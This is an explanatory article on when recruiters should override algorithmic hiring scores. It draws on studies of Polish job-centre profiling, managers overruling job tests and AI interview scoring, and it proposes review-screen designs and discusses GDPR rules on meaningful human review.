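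A clerk had to do more work to disagree with the software than to agree with it. When a clerk changed a classification, the software recorded the change and required a typed justification, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier article by the same two researchers. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

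A wrong profile was also hard to fix. Section 9 of the labour minister's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), let an office set a new profile if the person's situation changed during the agreed plan of action, and required a new one if the plan hadn't led to a job in time. Someone whose profile was wrong from the start and whose situation stayed the same therefore had to wait until the plan had failed. The software and the legal text also differed on the rules for changing a profile, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Unemployed people had no right to challenge the computer's result or demand that a person step in.

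Job centres didn't seem to think the profiles were good, although a low override rate could suggest that they were. In an official evaluation, 44% of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The rate also misses some of what clerks did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it, and some chose the answers they entered with the resulting profile in mind. A recruiter could do the same by lowering the weight of "recent experience" until a preferred applicant passed. This would not be logged as an override, and it would change every other applicant's score too.

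*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the limits of people's thinking. It identifies policy, organisation, professional practice and technology as the other influences on whether staff correct a result. That fits the contrast with Allegheny County, where workers declined to investigate about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed approval. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Allegheny's covers only the highest-risk calls, while the Polish rates cover everybody. But both groups of staff had an override function with some friction, and having one evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

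Applying this to hiring requires an inference, because Dell'Acqua, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, and Peng and colleagues all let participants depart from the software's advice, but none compared an easy override with a difficult one or with none. Recruiters are short of time and answer to managers, as the Polish clerks did, so it's reasonable to expect that a difficult override would deter them too. They may face even less pressure to use it. Some Polish clerks adjusted the result to meet the expectations of the unemployed person sitting across the desk, whereas the woman with the 60 isn't in the room when the recruiter decides whether to fill in the form.

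## When overriding a score improves a hiring decision and when it harms it

If overrides were easy, a recruiter could correct the obvious mistake in the score of the applicant who got 60 with one click. Recruiters could also reject people whom the software had rated correctly, or invite weak applicants they happened to like. The strongest argument against easy overrides is that recruiters who disagree with a score are often wrong.

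### How many overrides hit errors

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, each to interview or to reject, and 800 are right. A recruiter overrides 100 of the 1,000. With only two options, every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or reverses a right one. If 60 of the overrides correct errors and 40 create them, 820 decisions are right. If only 40 correct errors, 780 are right.

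| Overrides that hit errors, out of 100 | Right decisions, out of 1,000 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 740 | 74% |
| 40 | 780 | 78% |
| 50 | 800 | 80% |
| 60 | 820 | 82% |

In general, if h is the share of overrides that hit errors:

final accuracy = software's accuracy + override rate × (2h − 1)

When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them correct errors. The override rate is 10% in every row of the table, so an employer can't use that rate to tell a helpful reviewer from a harmful one.

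The first row shows the result of choosing 100 recommendations at random to override, since a fifth of all recommendations are wrong. The recruiter in the second row finds errors at twice that rate but still makes the decisions worse. Recruiters with Dell'Acqua's 85% tool were in a similar position, since most of their overrides were mistakes.

Overrides are less likely to improve accuracy when the software is already more accurate. If 950 of the 1,000 recommendations were right, a recruiter who overrode 100 could correct at most 50 errors. The other 50 overrides would reverse correct recommendations, so accuracy would be at best 95%, the same as with no overrides.

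### When one mistake costs more than the other

The threshold of one half changes when losing a suitable applicant costs more than a wasted interview. Let L be the cost of losing the applicant and W the cost of the interview. Overriding a rejection saves L if the software was wrong and costs W if it was right, so these overrides help when:

h > W ÷ (L + W)

Overriding a recommendation to interview somebody has the opposite effects, and the threshold becomes L ÷ (L + W).

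| Cost of losing a suitable applicant, in wasted interviews | Overridden rejections that must be errors | Overridden invitations that must be errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |

Overrides that lower accuracy can help an employer more than overrides that raise it. Suppose the employer considers losing a suitable applicant as bad as wasting four interviews. If a recruiter overrides 100 rejections and 40 of them were errors, accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, but the employer gains 40 suitable applicants, worth 160 interviews, and wastes 60 interviews. If a recruiter overrides 100 invitations and 60 of them were errors, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the employer saves 60 interviews and loses 40 suitable applicants, worth 160.

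Given these costs, it makes sense to give recruiters more freedom to advance low-scoring applicants than to reject high-scoring ones. But that assumes the employer can add an interview. If it has only 20 interview slots, inviting the woman who scored 60 means dropping someone else, and the override helps only if she is the better candidate.

### Managers who overruled a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. They couldn't name the job, but compare it to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm graded them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the grades but let them hire whom they liked.

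The paper's first version covered nearly 300,000 hires. The 2017 revision covers nearly 266,000, about a third of them made after the firms introduced the test. The figures below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired at the same location before and after testing, using other locations to account for general changes over time. Testing lengthened the average stay in the job by just over 25%. The first version of the paper reported a gain of about 15%, but it counted only jobs that had already ended, while the revision also accounts for people who were still employed. Both estimates come from firms that chose to buy the test, and other firms might gain less.

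So the test contained useful information. To see what happened when managers departed from it, the researchers counted an exception for each applicant passed over in favor of someone with a worse grade. If a manager has five green applicants, three yellow and two red, and hires one green and one yellow, the yellow hire was chosen over four greens, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, from hiring both reds over the other eight applicants, so the manager's exception rate is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

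A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter, or about six days given the median stay of 99 days. Locations with more exceptions also gained much less from introducing the test. If managers had made exceptions only because an interview revealed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better hires.

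Hoffman and colleagues used observational data and couldn't see job offers, so some of the exceptions they counted may not have been choices. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. To limit this problem, they compared managers at the same location who had similar numbers of applicants with similar grades. They also repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held.

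Another check compared exceptions with applicants whom the same manager passed over but hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Because a manager eventually hired these applicants, they may have been better than those who were never hired, which would make the exceptions look worse than they were.

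The study is good evidence that some managers overruled the test for bad reasons, but weaker evidence that a firm should forbid exceptions, because it included no managers who were barred from making them. Managers who made few exceptions may have chosen them well. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones.

### What length of stay leaves out

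Employee turnover was expensive for these firms because new hires spent their first weeks in paid training. But people also stay in a job because they have no better offer, and a long stay doesn't mean they do the work well. The company selling the test advertised it as a way to reduce turnover, so length of stay is also the measure on which the test was most likely to beat the managers.

For 62,427 workers at six of the firms, the researchers also had output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled. If managers had been accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers, the hires of managers who made more exceptions should have had higher output. They completed 0.11 fewer units per hour, against an average of 8.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, output was about the same for green, yellow and red hires. On this measure, managers did no better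 by departing from the test, but following it might not have helped either.

The employees in Hoffman and colleagues' study worked alone on one simple task, and the managers who chose them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. A manager hiring an engineer for their own team has more to judge and is more likely to find out about a bad choice. The researchers expect managers' private impressions to be more useful in complex jobs.

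### Formulas against intuition

Research on other kinds of selection suggests why managers might do badly when they depart from a score. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In each, either a formula or a person's overall judgement combined information about applicants, such as test results and interview ratings, to predict their performance at work or in education. The formula never used information that the person lacked.

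Using a formula raised the correlation between predicted and later job performance by more than 50%. A 50% increase would be a rise from 0.30 to 0.45, for example, which doesn't mean 50% more right decisions. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found a smaller advantage for formulas in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

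People seem to lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. An interviewer may treat a patchy work history as decisive for one candidate and overlook it for the next. Each change feels like a response to the individual and occasionally helps, but Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research in which such changes usually made predictions worse. A formula that applies a person's average weights generally predicts better than that person does, as it did with the business students who predicted baseball results.

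An override based on a general feeling about an applicant closely resembles such a departure. The comparison isn't exact, because these studies compared formulas with human judgement and didn't test what happens when people correct a formula's results. They also found weaknesses in how people combine information, not in how they gather it. That distinction matters for the applicant who scored 60, whose score is wrong because the software gathered the wrong information. Weighting information consistently doesn't help if the formula receives three years of experience instead of twelve.

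### Losing faith in an algorithm

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before they decided whether to stake a reward on its future forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it over a less accurate human, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

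Suppose a recruiter corrects a score because the software misread a career gap, then becomes suspicious and overrides ten other scores for no particular reason. If the software is right 80% of the time, the recruiter will probably fix two of those ten decisions and spoil eight. Including the applicant with the career gap, three decisions are better and eight are worse.

But removing the override may not make recruiters trust the score. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers had people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, with rewards for accuracy. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

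This gives an employer a reason to allow some harmful overrides. If recruiters would be right 70% of the time on their own, software that is right 80% of the time is worth using even if their overrides reduce that to 78%. The argument is weaker where the employer requires recruiters to use the software, though they may still find ways around it, as the Polish job-centre clerks did.

Allowing only small changes would limit the damage from bad overrides, but also the benefit of good ones. A recruiter who could move any score by up to five points could raise the applicant from 60 to 65, but the software would still reject her.

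### Recruiters and AI judging the same interviews

Most of this research predates current AI, which can assess what people say in an interview as well as what they put on a form. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial AI tool with four professional recruiters. The researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States, and both the AI and the recruiters scored recorded interviews with 1,019 applicants. Neither saw the other's scores. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI worked only from transcripts.

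About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2* | +3.9* |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9* | +1.2 |
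| Senior job title | +6.1* | −1.2 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

The recruiter's score added almost nothing to the AI score in predicting who found a new job or role. If recruiters had noticed important qualities that the AI missed, their scores should have improved the prediction.

However, both scores predicted very little. The AI score explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. No one measured how well these people worked. An applicant might change jobs because employers wanted them, because they searched harder or because they disliked the job they had. Avery and colleagues also didn't let recruiters see and correct the AI's scores, so the experiment shows whether the AI's or the recruiters' scores predicted better alone, but not whether overrides would have helped.

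*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), now titled *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, reports two experiments in which recruiters used AI output. The researchers ran them on the recruitment platform micro1, which supplied the AI interviewer. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. The outcome in both experiments was whether shortlisted candidates passed a final interview with a hiring manager.

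In the first, described earlier, only some recruiters saw the AI's reports. If people who missed the final interview are counted as failures, 46% of the candidates chosen with a report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without one. In the second, the employer either invited applicants to an AI interview before shortlisting or used its ordinary process. The pass rates were 54% and 34%, but with only 35 finalists in each group the difference could be due to chance.

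In the first experiment, recruiters with a report chose candidates whose CVs had lower automated scores, by 5.55 points on average. Their choices improved when they overrode the CV score because they had better evidence about the candidates' skills. This is almost the opposite of what happened in the firms with the job test. But that evidence came from an AI, and no group of candidates went straight from the AI's ratings to the final interview, so the experiment can't show whether the recruiters added anything. A manager's verdict in an interview is also a weaker measure than job performance.

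The second experiment gives another reason to be careful with LinkedIn data. Five months later, 23% of the applicants who had passed the AI interview reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had failed it and 16% of those who had never completed it. Aka and colleagues suggest that completing the interview mostly showed how keenly someone was looking for work. If so, a new job within a year may be a poor measure of a candidate's quality, including in the study by Avery and colleagues.

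### When the recruiter knows better

The case against overriding a score is strongest when the recruiter has the same information as the software and only weighs it differently, and much weaker when the recruiter has information the software lacks. People can also improve on a crude score, as most of Shu's participants did.

Averages can hide this difference. Suppose that 30 of a recruiter's 100 overrides correct a factual mistake, such as a misread date, and 27 of these turn a wrong decision into a right one. The other 70 rest on a general impression, and only 21 of them do so. In total, 48 overrides help and 52 harm, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79.6%. If the recruiter had made only the factual corrections, it would have risen to 82.4%. An employer that saw only the total might abolish overrides and lose the useful ones, including the correction for the woman with the career gap.

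Scores may also be unreliable for a recognisable group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have career gaps and the software is right about only 40 of them. If it is right about 760 of the other 900, its overall accuracy is still 80%. A recruiter who reversed every recommendation for applicants with gaps would correct 60 errors and introduce 40, raising accuracy from 40% to 60% within the group and from 80% to 82% overall. Reading the CVs would probably work better, and repairing the software would be better than either. But the recruiter first has to notice the pattern, and reviewers often follow biased recommendations.

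Avery and colleagues looked for such a problem and found no difference by gender or ethnicity in how well the scores predicted outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because the scores predicted so little for anyone. The gender and ethnic mix of the top quarter of candidates did depend on whether the AI or the recruiters ranked them. Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority applicants made up 37% of the AI's and 30% of the recruiters'. Nobody knows who the best candidates were, so these figures can't establish which list was fairer, but they do show that human judgement isn't a neutral standard for correcting the software.

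Employers may also want a person to review scores for reasons other than accuracy. A score could correctly predict that people caring for a relative leave a job sooner, and the employer might still refuse to hold that against them. If a reviewer overrides the score to invite such an applicant, the override may count as a mistake in data on length of stay, even though it is what the employer wanted. An applicant may also want a person to correct a false record of her career, whether or not the correction changes who gets the job.

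The evidence that human assessment makes applicants more willing to take part is weaker. Avery and colleagues told people invited to a recorded interview whether a person or an AI would assess it. Those expecting an AI were about three percentage points less likely to complete the interview, a difference that could be due to chance. The interview format made a much larger difference, with 40% completing a recorded interview and 68% attending a live one.

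## Designing the review so that people can correct the score

A good review screen would help a recruiter correct factual mistakes, such as the misread career gap, without encouraging overrides based on a hunch. Employers can choose when the recruiter sees the score, what it looks like, what instructions come with it and how much work each decision takes. Researchers have tested only some of these choices on people selecting job applicants, so part of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as reading X-rays.

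### Showing the score after a first judgement

If the recruiter reads the CV before seeing the software's score of 60, the score can't affect what they notice. If they also record their own rating, say 80, any later adjustment starts from that number instead of the software's. Both explanations of anchoring, insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility (the tendency to notice facts that fit a number already seen), therefore predict less of it. The recorded rating also gives the employer the first estimate it needs to calculate the weight on advice.

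Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested when to show people an automated ranking in a hiring task. Their 122 participants, mostly students, played hiring managers at a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they listened to one-minute recordings of six applicants introducing themselves and chose one as sales manager. One group had no help. Another group, before listening, saw an automated ranking that graded two applicants A, two B and two C. The rest made a choice, then saw the same ranking and could change their minds.

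| | No ranking | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an A applicant, first task | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Chose an A applicant, first three tasks | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Seconds taken, first task | 423 | 442 | 466 |
| Seconds taken, last task | 277 | 260 | 274 |
| Satisfaction with the decision, last task (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.74 | 5.93 |
| Rise in confidence at selecting staff (1 to 7) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

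The ranking made no clear difference to the quality of decisions. The gap in the first task was not statistically significant (p = .08), and by the fourth task nearly everyone chose an A. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how long they took. But people who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions across the tasks, and their confidence in their ability to select staff (self-efficacy) rose more steeply.

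People may have been satisfied because the later ranking agreed with their first choice 84% of the time, so it usually seemed to confirm that choice. The ranking was also always right, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a score later protects people from a wrong one.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of wrong advice. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, and advice presented as coming from an AI contradicted the statements in the last case. One group saw the advice before judging, and the other judged first. Across two experiments, wrong advice made judgements less accurate, particularly when people saw it before judging. The comparison shows how far early advice misled people, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have kept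 to a good judgement after seeing the advice.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they mostly kept. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings that experts normally agree about, diagnosing first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right.

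Overall accuracy was 91% when the radiologists saw the AI's advice at once and 90% when they saw it later, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 5% of the diagnoses that the AI disagreed with. With so few participants, small differences are uncertain, but the pattern fits a conclusion in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) that experts who decide first use an AI's advice less, even when it is more accurate than they are.

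Whether that matters depends on how accurate the score is. In the earlier example of a recruiter who was more accurate than the software, ignoring the score reduced accuracy only a little, but giving it too much weight reduced accuracy a lot. An employer should therefore worry more about anchoring than about stubbornness if its score is mediocre, and the reverse if its score is very accurate.

Deciding first added no time in the X-ray experiment, where both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but both groups had to examine every image anyway. A recruiter who must rate every applicant before seeing any scores has to read all 200 CVs, which takes ten hours, so the software saves no reading. A quicker compromise is to use the scores to choose which CVs the recruiter reads, but hide the scores until the recruiter has rated those CVs.

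### Numbers, bands and red marks

People may stay closer to a precise score than to a round one, though the effect in Shu's experiment was only about 0.6 of a point. Grouping scores into bands would round them, but it would also make applicants who scored 69 and 70 look different in kind if the boundary fell between them.

The X-ray experiment offers the best evidence on this. The software showed its confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw these results from the start identified 20% of the findings with a confidence of 55% to 59% and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. For radiologists who had diagnosed first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the identification rate jumped at the threshold by 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the results from the start and by 11 for those who had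 diagnosed first.

The triangle gave almost no information beyond the percentage beside it, except where the software's makers had set the threshold. A red mark on every score below 70 would probably have a similar effect on recruiters. Employers who want to use bands could avoid placing a boundary at the cut-off, or leave out the colours.

Splitting a score into parts might help reviewers see where it went wrong. Kupfer and colleagues gave some participants one overall percentage per applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The second group spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds against 106 for the first job) but checked the applicants' individual pages no more thoroughly. They chose slightly more of the right people, 4.28 out of five against 4.17 for the first job and 4.43 against 4.26 for the second, but neither difference was significant.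 The paper's advice to show less aggregated data therefore goes beyond its results.

Removing the score altogether prevents anchoring but also discards any useful information it contains. A button that reveals the score on request is a compromise between removing the score and always showing it.

### Explanations and pauses for thought

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether explaining how software reached a score helps reviewers spot faulty steps, although the experiment was about food, not hiring. A recruiter might not notice, for example, if the screen said "three years of experience" beside a CV that lists twelve.

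In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, correct on 75% of the meals, listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, much as the hiring software missed nine years of work. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

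Some participants saw this explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of how confident the AI was. Others got one of three designs meant to make them think first: clicking to see the suggestion, making their own choice before seeing it, or waiting 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and doctors already used some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

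| | No AI | Explanation at once | Explanation with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

People who saw the explanation at once almost never found the overlooked ingredient. No group received suggestions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explaining made matters worse. It does show that displaying a list of what the software recognised isn't enough to make people check it. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports a hiring experiment whose conclusion is stated in the title. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content.

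Forced thinking more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those working without AI. It also didn't improve the overall result. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the explanation at once. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so an employer has no strong reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

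Participants rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more when success meant choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the suggestion was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the overlooked ingredient, which is closer to what a recruiter has to do when checking a score.

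None of these designs included a question about why the AI might be wrong, though that is the obvious one to ask a recruiter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies such prompts to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can overload people and worsen their performance. Recruiters may also start to answer mechanically after a hundred CVs, even if the question helped at first. The food experiment didn't test this, because no participant answered more than 26 questions.

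*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends comparing people who work alone, people who get a prediction, and people who get a prediction tied to specific evidence. That comparison would show whether citing a line of the CV works better than giving a general reason such as "limited experience".

### Warnings, training and accountability

Reviewers who believe that a system rarely fails have little reason to check it, and reviewers may feel less responsible for a decision they share with software. Kupfer and colleagues tried to correct both problems in their hiring experiment, where each list of ten applicants contained three faulty ratings.

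One group got only basic instructions for the dashboard. Another also learned how the AI assessed applicants, and read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The remaining participants read that data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

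| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages visited, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own choices (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

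An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with basic instructions.

The warning made people check more, though only some of the measures changed significantly. For the second job, the clearest change was in time spent reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which rose from 15 to 32 seconds. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants, even though they thought they had. Stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

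The experiment may have missed a real benefit. Each group had only about 30 people, and those with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room to improve. Still, an employer that treats higher page counts as proof of better decisions would make the same mistake as the participants. A warning also did not stop the European professionals from shifting towards a discriminatory model's choices.

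Practice may work better than a warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of process control in which people who saw the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. A recruiter could spend perhaps an hour practising on ten old applications, including one in which the software misread a career gap, and learn the right answer after each. The main risk is that seeing the software fail will cause algorithm aversion.

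Training could also cover how the software gets its facts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that transcribes recorded interviews and then scores applicants' fit from 0 to 100. A reviewer who knows about the transcription step can look for misheard words. In the running example, a reviewer who knows that the software works out experience from dates can look for mistakes in that step.

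Accountability has mixed results too. Holding people responsible for accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations but made no difference in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. As a possible reason, they cite earlier research in which decisions improved when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result. An employer applying that research would ask whether the recruiter read the work history before rejecting someone, and wouldn't punish a recruiter because one invited applicant interviewed badly. Asking such questions takes a manager's time, and recruiters may learn to produce records that look careful.

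### Equal friction

Many systems require a reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the score. In the payoff model from the section on override functions, if writing a reason takes an effort of 0.2 and the recruiter doesn't fear blame, the recruiter must be 60% sure that an applicant deserves an interview before overriding a rejection. If accepting the rejection also requires a reason, the effort cancels out and the threshold falls to 50%. If a bad override also brings blame (b = 1), requiring a reason for both decisions lowers the threshold only from 73% to 67%, because a bad override still brings more blame than wrongly accepting a rejection.

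No hiring experiment compares requiring reasons only for changing a score with requiring them for accepting it too. Clerks in the Polish job centres had to give reasons only for changes and rarely made changes, but they were under other pressures too. Agudo and colleagues describe a Spanish system called RisCanvi, which assesses the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Officials click one button to validate its assessment or another to modify it, and never record a judgement of their own. They agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only about two in ten of the people it labels high-risk go on to reoffend. Neither example isolates the effect of effort on these decisions, so the case for making a score as easy to change as to accept rests mainly on reasoning.

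Requiring as much effort to agree with a score as to override it also fails if the software automatically rejects candidates on the seventh day, because a recruiter can agree by waiting and skip the form. The employer has to remove the timer, or at least stop it from rejecting candidates before a person has decided on them.

At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for 200 decisions takes an hour and 40 minutes, and tired recruiters will paste in the same sentence. Choosing from a short list would be quicker, and the list could separate "the software got a fact wrong" from "I weigh the facts differently". Recruiters who choose the first reason could be required to mark the relevant line of the CV. That would make it harder to present a hunch as a correction, and would show the employer which mistakes recur.

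If losing a good applicant is much worse than wasting an interview, it makes sense to ask recruiters for more justification to reject an applicant than to invite one to interview. But each decision should require the same justification whether or not the recruiter agrees with the software.

### Time, workload and the unread pile

More time gives people a chance to move further from an anchor. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe this with a version of Bayes' rule. Leaving out two terms that matter less here, a person's odds that an applicant is suitable are:

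odds = odds from the CV × (odds from the score)^β

The weight a recruiter gives the score can be written as β, which is 1 for a rational recruiter and more than 1 for an anchored one. Suppose the CV suggests odds of 4 to 1 that an applicant is suitable, and her score of 60 justifies halving those odds. A recruiter with β = 1 halves them once, to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that she is suitable, and invites her. A recruiter with β = 3 halves them three times, to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance, and rejects her.

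In an online experiment, Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time per decision agreed less often with an AI's wrong predictions. They then gave extra time only to cases where the AI's confidence was low. People became better at rejecting its wrong, low-confidence predictions, but overall performance stayed about the same. The approach also depends on the software assigning low confidence to results that are likely to be wrong. A program that misreads a date may still assign full confidence to the result.

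Employers with many applicants can't spend more time on every applicant. *Better Together* considers some kind of filtering unavoidable when thousands apply, as in its second experiment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that a human reviewer is weak protection without the time, authority and information to correct the system.

A recruiter can quickly check what the filter is missing by reading a random sample of CVs from below the cut-off. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants score below 70, 15 of them wrongly. Reading 15 of the 150 CVs at random takes 45 minutes and has an 81% chance of including at least one wrongly rejected applicant. Reading 30 takes an hour and a half and raises the chance to 97%. These figures assume that the recruiter recognises a mistake from the CV, which is more likely if the sampled CVs are mixed with those of high scorers and the scores are hidden.

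The sample offers little protection to any one applicant. The woman with the 60 has only a 10% chance of being among the 15. Her best hope is that the recruiter finds the same mistake in someone else's application and the employer then checks everyone with a career gap. For that to help her, the employer has to hold the rejection emails until somebody has read the sample. None of the hiring experiments tested such sampling, so the argument for it rests only on arithmetic.

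### The example, screen by screen

Suppose the employer has learned about the misread gaps from an earlier sample. The recruiter's opening screen now contains 75 applications in random order: the 50 above the cut-off, ten flagged ones from below it, and 15 picked at random from the rest. The software flags an application when the dates on the CV span many more years than it counted as experience. The woman's CV covers 14 years but the software counted three, so her application is among the ten flagged.

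The recruiter opens the candidate's CV and sees no score, colour or rank. They read her work history, rate her 80 and provisionally decide to interview her.

The next screen shows the score of 60 without a red mark, along with the information the software used to calculate it. The part of her CV that the software used appears next to "three years of experience", and the recruiter has to confirm or correct the figure before continuing. The recruiter changes it to twelve, and the software recalculates her score, which rises above 70.

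The decision screen offers "interview" and "reject". Neither is selected in advance, and both have the same short list of reasons. The recruiter chooses "interview" and marks that the software got a fact wrong. The decision takes effect immediately, and the hiring manager sees the corrected score. The system sends no rejections until the recruiter has reviewed every application in the batch and the employer has dealt with any recurring mistake.

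| Change | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Rating before the score appears | Experiments on X-rays, mock trials and food for resisting wrong advice; a hiring experiment for satisfaction only |
| No red mark at the cut-off | The X-ray experiment |
| Confirming the facts behind the score | Reasoning; the food experiment suggests that merely displaying them does little |
| Training with past errors | Process-control studies; a hiring experiment found that a warning increased checking but didn't improve choices |
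| No outcome selected in advance | Experiments on defaults in other fields |
| The same reasons for either decision | Reasoning |
| Flagging partly counted work histories | Reasoning |
| Random sample from below the cut-off | Reasoning |

At three minutes each, the 75 applications take three and three-quarter hours, plus a little time for the ratings and reasons. That is well under the ten hours needed to read every application, but more than the two and a half hours this recruiter had before. Nobody reads the other 125 applicants' CVs. The sample can reveal a scoring mistake that is common among them, but an applicant affected by an unusual mistake will still get a rejection email, because no recruiter had a reason to stop it.

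## What the law counts as meaningful human review, and how to test for it

Suppose the employer in the invented example keeps its old screen, and its recruiter can override any score with one click but never has. The recruiter might reject everyone below 70 without opening a CV, or might read all 200 CVs and agree with the software every time, though that is unlikely. The override rate is zero in both cases, but several laws would treat them differently.

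If the recruiter does nothing and the timer sends the rejection on day seven, the position is much simpler, because no human took part.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

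Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a hiring decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing if the recruiter's review is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

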